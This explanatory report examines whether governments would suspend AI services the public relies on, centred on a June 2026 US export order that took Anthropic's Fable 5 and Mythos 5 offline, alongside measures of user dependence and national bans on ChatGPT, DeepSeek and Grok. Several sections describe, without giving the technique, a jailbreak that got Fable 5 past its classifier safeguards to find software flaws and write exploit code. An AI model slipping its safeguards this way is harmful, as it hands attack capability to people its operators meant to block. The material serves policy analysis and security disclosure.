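# Would governments suspend a dangerous AI service that the public depends on?

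## What an emergency restriction on AI is, and what it would interrupt

An emergency restriction on AI is a government order that quickly limits or stops an AI service already in use because of a serious and urgent risk. These services are mostly chatbots and the models behind them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to write and program, and businesses connect their own software to them. The most likely targets are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, tend to appear in them first.

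An emergency restriction is a government order, unlike a company's decision to retire a product. It also differs from ordinary regulation, which mostly sets standing rules in advance. The United States issued an emergency restriction against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such orders are rare, and it is unclear whether a government would issue one against a service that much of the public relies on, and keep it in force after people complained. Much depends on how much the order takes away and who is affected.

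### From slowing a service to closing a building

Officials can restrict an AI service without shutting it down completely. A hypothetical company, Alder, has an assistant with 30 million personal users. Software firms connect their products to it, and a chain of clinics uses it to turn doctors' dictation into patient records. In "agent mode", the assistant operates other software by itself. The service runs on two models, the month-old Alder 2 and the weaker Alder 1. Officials learn that criminals are using Alder 2 in agent mode to break into water utilities.

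| Order | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the service | Mass automated requests, including the criminals' and the software firms' overnight jobs | Ordinary chat; dictation, with delays |
| Disable a capability | Agent mode, for criminals and for people who book travel with it | Chat and dictation |
| Limit who may use it | All 30 million personal accounts | Clinics and other vetted organisations |
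| Suspend one model | Everything on Alder 2 | The same app, running on Alder 1 |
| Suspend the company's service | Both models, the app, and outside products that rely on them | Rival companies' services |
| Shut a data centre | Every computer in the building, including those that other firms rent | Whatever Alder runs elsewhere, possibly Alder 2 itself |

The top three rows are graduated measures, meaning steps short of suspension. A suspension temporarily stops all access to a model or service. The rows run roughly from mild to strong for Alder, but users would not always rank them that way. For example, a person with a personal account would lose all access if officials limited it to vetted organisations, but would lose little if they suspended Alder 2 and left Alder 1 running.

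Shutting down a data centre is an imprecise way to suspend an AI service, because AI companies rent space from one another and the order could also take down a competitor's service. On September 3, 2026, a failure at a Memphis site took down Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, for about three and a half hours. The company apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). ITPro reported that Anthropic rents all the capacity at one SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1.

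### Dependence is the loss left after switching

How much an order hurts is not the same as how many people use the service. Dependence here means the loss users suffer when a service stops, after they have switched to the best available substitute, which may be another company's service or an older version of the same one. For a single user:

dependence = value of the service − value of the best substitute + cost of switching

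A service with fewer users can cause a larger loss when it is suspended, as a made-up example shows. Ten million people use a chatbot that each of them values at $10 a month. They can switch within a minute to a free rival that they value at $9.80, so losing the chatbot costs each of them 20 cents a month, or $2 million in all. Elsewhere, 4,000 hospital pharmacists and nurses use software that checks drug orders against patient records. No rival product connects to those records, so losing the software means checking by hand, which adds 25 hours of work a month for each of them. At $60 an hour, that costs $1,500 each and $6 million in all, three times the chatbot users' loss, not counting the errors that manual checks miss.

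The loss depends on which alternatives the order leaves available. If it also covers the free rival and every similar service, the chatbot's users lose the full $10 each, and their total loss rises from $2 million a month to $100 million.

People depend on AI for convenience, paid work and essential services (hospitals, banks, government offices), and through emotional attachment. There is good evidence for some of these kinds of dependence and almost none for others.

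### Convenience

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. In the United States, 75% of adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and 30% use it every day, according to *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), a release from a technology trade association. These totals count occasional users together with heavy ones, and they don't show what either group would use if a service were suspended.

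A closer measure is how much people would have to be paid to go without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each of about 1,900 American users one randomly chosen sum, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. They estimated a demand curve from the share who refused at each price. Half of users would give up AI for about $11. The mean was $124.50, because a minority wanted far more, and 12% refused even $500. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total value to American users at $183 billion a year, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

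The question was about losing every AI tool at once, so for most people these sums probably overstate the loss of any single service. The average respondent used 2.6 products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The offers were also hypothetical. The gap between the median and the mean still matters for politics, because it means a suspension would mildly annoy most users but make a few very angry.

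In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a quarter of the public expected significant disruption, including roughly a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI and a third of those who did not. These are people's predictions about themselves from a year ago, and the question was again about losing all AI.

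### Paid work

In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers used AI on the job (Kemp 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). By August, 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. AI fills a much smaller share of working time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) gives a national tracker's estimates that in May AI accounted for 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them.

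A few people get most of that saving. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults over the summer and found that 9% of workers save eight hours a week or more and account for over half of all the hours saved. Employers had noticed little effect by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over three years.

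All of this is self-reported, and time saved is measured against using no AI, so it does not show what a worker loses by moving to the next-best model. The June 2026 order made it possible to measure that loss directly. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Claude Fable 5, one of the two models, in the three days between its release and the order. While they had it, 82% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) named Fable 5. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and three quarters named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

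Their output barely changed. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who never used Fable 5, to cancel out anything that affected everyone in those weeks. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes that projects accepted within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model came out. When Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their changes named it.

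These people's dependence on Fable 5 was close to zero, but this was an easy test. Three days is hardly enough to form a habit. More than nine in ten of their changes already went through before the release, so Fable 5 had little room to improve on that rate. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved 95% of the changes themselves. They also had a very good substitute, a two-week-old model from the same company that worked with the same tools. The episode doesn't show what would have happened if the order had covered every Claude model.

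Outages give some idea of a wider loss. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI service failures and matched it to automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger that records both the release of a new trading program and every trade the program makes. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of normal. It was as low again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running carried on with their two main kinds of trade as usual. (A third kind, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, did drop, for reasons Wu leaves unresolved.)

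Using AI to write software is a different kind of reliance from running software that depends on AI. If the service is suspended, a trader who writes a program with Claude's help can wait a few days, but a clinic whose software calls a model for every patient record stops at once. Wu's outages lasted only hours, though, and the ledger does not record who switched to another provider during them.

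Going without any AI for four days looks worse. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, did this and kept diaries. They postponed or dropped tasks and accepted rougher work, and one worked overtime. Some also found that asking a colleague worked better than asking the chatbot. Ten people chosen for their heavy use don't represent a workforce, and the study's rules prevented them from switching to a different chatbot, the obvious remedy.

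### Essential services

The figures are weakest for institutions that have built AI into essential work, and this is the kind of dependence most likely to deter an official from suspending a service. Gallup's polling for the end of 2025, as reported by The HR Digest, found that 64% of finance employees and 41% of healthcare employees used AI. A quarter earlier, the shares were 58% and 37%, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Anyone who used AI a few times a year counted as a user, so the 41% could include a nurse who only has a chatbot tidy up an occasional email. Before signing an order, an official would want to know how many hospitals use a model for some step of patient care and have no manual way to do it, which a survey of staff habits can't show. This kind of dependence is probably growing. Anthropic has announced an alliance with DXC Technology, an IT services company, to build Claude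 into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

The outage of September 3 showed that substitutes can fail together. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident logs and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. A person can open another chatbot in seconds, but a business program tied to one supplier can switch only if engineers have prepared for it beforehand. No company has linked the failures. ITPro reports an unconfirmed theory that users leaving Grok and Claude overloaded ChatGPT. If so, rivals might not be able to absorb the traffic when a large service is suspended.

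However, minutes of downtime and numbers of complaints do not measure losses. Across four AI apps, the number of days on which complaints about a service ran above ten times their usual level rose from six in early 2025 to 51 in early 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. During one outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa's computing department, ITS, posted that it had seen no direct impact on campus users so far.

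### Emotional attachment

Some users are attached to a particular model, including its tone and its memory of them, and wouldn't accept an equally capable model as a replacement. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested even though a newer model was available. The formula above still applies to these users, with the value of the substitute near zero. It is hard to say how many people feel this way. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 22% used AI for self-expression, but that is at best a loose proxy for attachment, and Oh and colleagues deliberately left emotional reliance out of their study.

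### Comparing cases

Governments have faced similar choices over other AI services, popular products and embedded suppliers. Six questions make those cases comparable.

1. How many people lose something, once they have switched to whatever is left?
2. Does a substitute exist, and can people reach it in minutes, or only after months of engineering?
3. How visible is the harm? Injured people on the news are one thing, and a classified estimate of what a model could do is another.
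4. Is the supplier domestic, with local employees, investors and friends in the legislature?
5. Who can give the order: one official in an afternoon, or an agency that must first persuade a court?
6. What ends it: a stated requirement that the supplier can meet (an exit condition), an expiry date, or only a change of mind?

Each case has one of three outcomes. In the first, officials knew of a serious risk and had some means to act, but never gave an order. These cases are easy to miss because they have no order date and often no document, and a list of orders alone would make governments look bolder than they are. In the second, officials gave an order and kept it until the supplier had dealt with the risk. A restriction that ended because the supplier met its exit condition therefore counts as kept. In the third, officials gave an order and dropped it while the risk remained. Kept and dropped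 orders can be hard to tell apart when a company promises a fix and officials accept the promise. The sign to look for is whether anyone tested the fix before access came back.

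## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted partners who use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. The extra safeguards on Fable 5 included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Three days after the launch, a government order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

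### From a phone call to a shutdown

The government knew that Fable 5 would be released. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both sources lean towards Anthropic, but CEPA, a think tank, also reports that the US and Britain reviewed Fable 5 before the launch.

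Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over who could use an earlier version of Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when officials asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals inside the country.

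The order began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies' models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding, and the agency said Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

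There are conflicting accounts of Friday, June 12. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

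Lutnick's letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models without a licence, whether they were in the United States or abroad. It did not require a complete shutdown, but it took effect immediately, under threat of criminal penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) therefore announced the end of access to both models for all customers, while every other Claude model remained available. This wider effect probably suited officials, who had spent the day asking the company to withdraw the model altogether.

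Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Talks stalled on Tuesday, June 16, and both models were still off on the evening of June 18, although Politico was reporting a possible deal. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

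### An export rule applied to a chatbot

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It is private and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

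The other power, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

In his letter, Lutnick repeated the risk named in the regulation but did not give the facts behind it. News reports described this differently. Bloomberg, in a story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. Gizmodo noted that the letter did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy.

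The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer goes to Toronto. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department published opinions that remote use of software is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

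The government could argue that access amounts to an export because rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how export rules treat ordinary software. Showing a controlled program's source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, but handing over the version that a computer runs does not, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

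Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A dangerous answer from Fable 5 might therefore itself be an export. This argument would cover only some answers, so to justify blocking all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was more critical, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

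Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was pending.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the significance of a report that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic described it as a way to get help with routine defensive work.

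Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried eight models on the exploit, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

The company obviously wanted this result, but at least one outsider who read Amazon's report agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, concluded that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask: find the bugs, fix them and test the fix. Getting the model to turn its output into test scripts took "a multistep and manual process", as she put it in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. (Anthropic had given her the report.)

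These findings make the demonstration look minor, but on June 12 officials also had to consider what else the technique might unlock, which a few harmless examples could not show. Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if those safeguards are easy to bypass, Fable 5 could pose the kind of risk that would prompt intervention against other technologies.

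The NSA apparently thought that the models' safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

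The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards its order had treated as inadequate. However, Anthropic is the only source for this, and officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

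At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order as based on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Both sides therefore cite the same testers, and outsiders can't tell which side is right without CAISI's results.

### Who objected and who defended the order

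Many of the first complaints came from people who defend computer networks. Companies with Mythos 5 had been using it to find flaws in their own systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that the order cut into the time they had left before attackers made full use of AI. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), though Reuters counted more than 80. The executives argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Some of them worked at Google, which sells a competing model.

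On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, who had tested Fable 5, and which specific criteria would end the restriction. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some frontier models might need export restrictions, but wanted clear and consistent rules for them. Anthropic similarly agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

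Allied countries objected to the order, which treated a hospital in London the same as a user in Moscow. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might have been disproportionate but rejected the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

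Most of the order's defenders were in the administration, and they blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as its model. One senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

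In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer argued more generally that when a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but it only works if someone judges the merits soon afterwards. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and set no date for a review.

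Critics also accused the government of improvising. Jassy's warning had reached Bessent partly because Jassy happened to be on a call with the White House. On June 2, ten days before the order that took the models offline, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. "Things feel very ad hoc," said Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

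Kessler told the July hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He admitted that other departments had not reviewed it, but said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. Even if he is right about the law, the decision could have been hasty.

The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was challenging that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

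Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Another official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. This is evidence against the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. However, the government made its request to OpenAI before a general launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after one. Hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic without being the reason they acted.

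### What Anthropic changed and promised

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement is more specific.

- A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
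- Before broad release, government testers will get expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique.

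Only the classifier changed how Fable 5 behaved. Some of the other promises extended work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure of the proposed scale, because weaker models could do the same things.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to a hearing or an appeal.

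### Why the government lifted the order

The official explanation is that Anthropic dealt with the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials had told the company the restrictions would end once it addressed their security concerns. Anthropic then built the classifier, CAISI tested it, and Lutnick lifted the controls.

But officials had reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model, and they settled for a classifier that blocks one technique. The classifier was also not the reason Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first. The government managed that model's risk by limiting who could use it.

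Officials may instead have accepted so little because they realised their evidence was weak. Over more than two weeks of almost daily talks, they had time to hear that cheaper models could produce the same exploit. No official quoted in these accounts admitted changing their mind, and Kessler was still defending the original assessment in July. That isn't strong evidence against this explanation, since the new classifier let officials back down without admitting a mistake.

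There is less evidence that public pressure worked. The executives sent their letter on June 14, and two days later the talks stalled with the controls still in place. The customer sued three days before the partial release, and the lawmakers' deadline for answers fell on the day of the release, but the timing alone is not enough to conclude that either caused it.

Rozenshtein suggested early on that the government had its own reason to settle, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry.

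Anthropic was also under pressure because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Open conflict with the administration could have obstructed the sale, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Amodei stepped back from the later talks, and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. According to Fortune, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei's hands-off role helped reduce friction, so part of the obstacle may have been personal.

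Alternatively, the government may only have wanted time to strengthen its own defences. On June 12 an official said the model had to stay locked down until this was done, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order's 18-day length and the early return of Mythos 5 to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure both fit this explanation. But in his letters, Lutnick credited safeguards, progress in the talks and Anthropic's commitments.

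The most likely explanation is a bargain in which Anthropic offered a real but narrow fix and closer cooperation, and officials accepted because they had too little evidence to hold out for more. CAISI tested the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, so the order counts as one that stayed in force until the supplier had dealt with the risk, though this rests only on Anthropic's word. If the jailbreak was as minor as the company claims, keeping the order in force for 18 days was less of an achievement.

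### How far the case goes

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| How many people lost something after switching? | Many lost access, but probably few lost much; some security teams may have lost more |
| Could they reach a substitute? | Yes, usually within minutes: Opus 4.8 or a rival's model |
| How visible was the harm? | Barely: a private research report and no publicly identified victims |
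| Was the supplier domestic? | Yes, and worth $965 billion, but on bad terms with the administration |
| Who could give the order? | The Commerce Secretary, by letter, without going to court first |
| What ended it? | Private talks about "security concerns", with no published exit condition |

The US government restricted Anthropic, one of the country's most valuable private companies, about a day after a warning, even though the evidence was disputed, the legal authority was doubtful and there were no visible victims. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have made the decision easier, so a company with better relations might have received a quieter request, as OpenAI did.

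The case is much weaker evidence about a service that people have long relied on. Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is how many could use it, and they had been able to for only three days. The programmers in Hua's study mostly went back to Opus 4.8 and got about as much done as before. Hospitals had had little time to build Fable 5 into patient care, and those already using older Claude models could keep using them. Officials would have faced a much harder choice if the order had covered every Claude model.

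## Other AI services that governments blocked or left running

The June 2026 order covered models that people had used for three days. Other governments have blocked chatbots that already had an established user base, though usually a recent one. Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) counted 14 government bans on ChatGPT, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 13 countries up to February 2026. Surfshark sells software for getting around such bans. Eight of the bans were narrow. Seven kept DeepSeek off government systems or devices, and one, in Turkey, covered only some of Grok's content. The other six affected the general public.

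| Block | Ground | Length | Condition for return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | EU data protection law | Four weeks | A published list of privacy and age measures | Access returned with some measures still to come |
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | EU data protection law | No end date | Fix every problem the investigation found | App left the stores, website stayed open |
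| South Korea, DeepSeek, February 2025 | Korean data protection law | 72 days | Comply with that law | Downloads resumed with one fix unverified |
| Indonesia, Grok, January 2026 | Ministry's decision on sexual deepfakes | Several weeks | None reported | Access returned |
| Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Regulator's decision on obscene images | Several weeks | Effective safeguards | Access returned |
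| Philippines, Grok, January 2026 | Cybercrime Prevention Act | Several weeks | Comply with the national fair use policy | Access returned |

### Privacy orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. The Garante issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It suspected a data breach and objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

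Within two weeks, in a notice of April 12 (Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*), the Garante gave OpenAI until April 30 to explain how it used personal data, let people correct or delete false statements about themselves, let them object to the use of their data in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI said it had met the conditions, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, as Fortune (2023) reported. The company offered its new opt-out form to users across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so the Italian order also changed the service elsewhere in Europe.

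Some of the terms were light. OpenAI only had to address the central complaint, the missing legal basis, by citing either consent or "legitimate interest" instead of its contract with users. The Garante put off deciding whether the new basis was valid. The order lasted until OpenAI had delivered the notices and opt-outs, but the Garante accepted a promise of proper age verification by September 30. Until then, the age check relied on whatever age people typed in. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noticed that the Garante sounded much more conciliatory at the end than at the start, and thought criticism of the ban might be the reason.

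DeepSeek was less cooperative. On January 28, 2025, the Garante gave the company 20 days to say what data it collected. DeepSeek replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy, that it had removed its app from the stores, and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and issued an order the same day, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The order bars DeepSeek from handling Italians' data until it has fixed every problem the Garante identifies, according to the lawyer D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

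Italians could still use DeepSeek through its website or a copy of the app they already had after the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, told it to stop processing their data. The Garante wrote to an association of smaller internet providers but had no power to make them block the site. Italian law provides that power against pirated football and illegal betting, but not against breaches of privacy, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, in Italian, that its answers could be false (The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026)).

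Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025) reports that DeepSeek admitted it had neglected some of South Korea's privacy rules. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission stopped new downloads of the app from February 15 and advised people who already had it not to type personal information into it. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the website stayed open.

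The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and had not obtained consent to send data abroad. DeepSeek then published a Korean privacy policy and let users keep their data out of training. It also added age checks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Downloads resumed on April 28, although an official said the commission had not yet confirmed that the transferred prompts had been deleted (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The commission did not close its investigation until November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek*.

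### Three countries block Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI, which then ran Grok, limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked the chatbot anyway on January 10, the first country to deny all access to it, according to Dawn (2026). Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had already demanded stronger safeguards, and the companies had responded mostly by pointing to their system for user complaints (Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026)). In the Philippines, officials acting on President Marcos's instructions asked the telecoms regulator to block Grok within 24 hours (Marketing-Interactive's *Philippines orders takedown of AI chatbot Grok, following Indonesia and Malaysia*).

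The image tool caused the harm, but all three countries lost access to the whole chatbot. A telecoms regulator can block a website, but only the company can switch off a single feature.

Surfshark says these blocks lasted several weeks, but doesn't say when each one ended or what xAI promised in return. It is therefore unclear whether anyone tested new safeguards before access returned, and whether these orders count as kept or dropped.

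### What Italian programmers lost without ChatGPT

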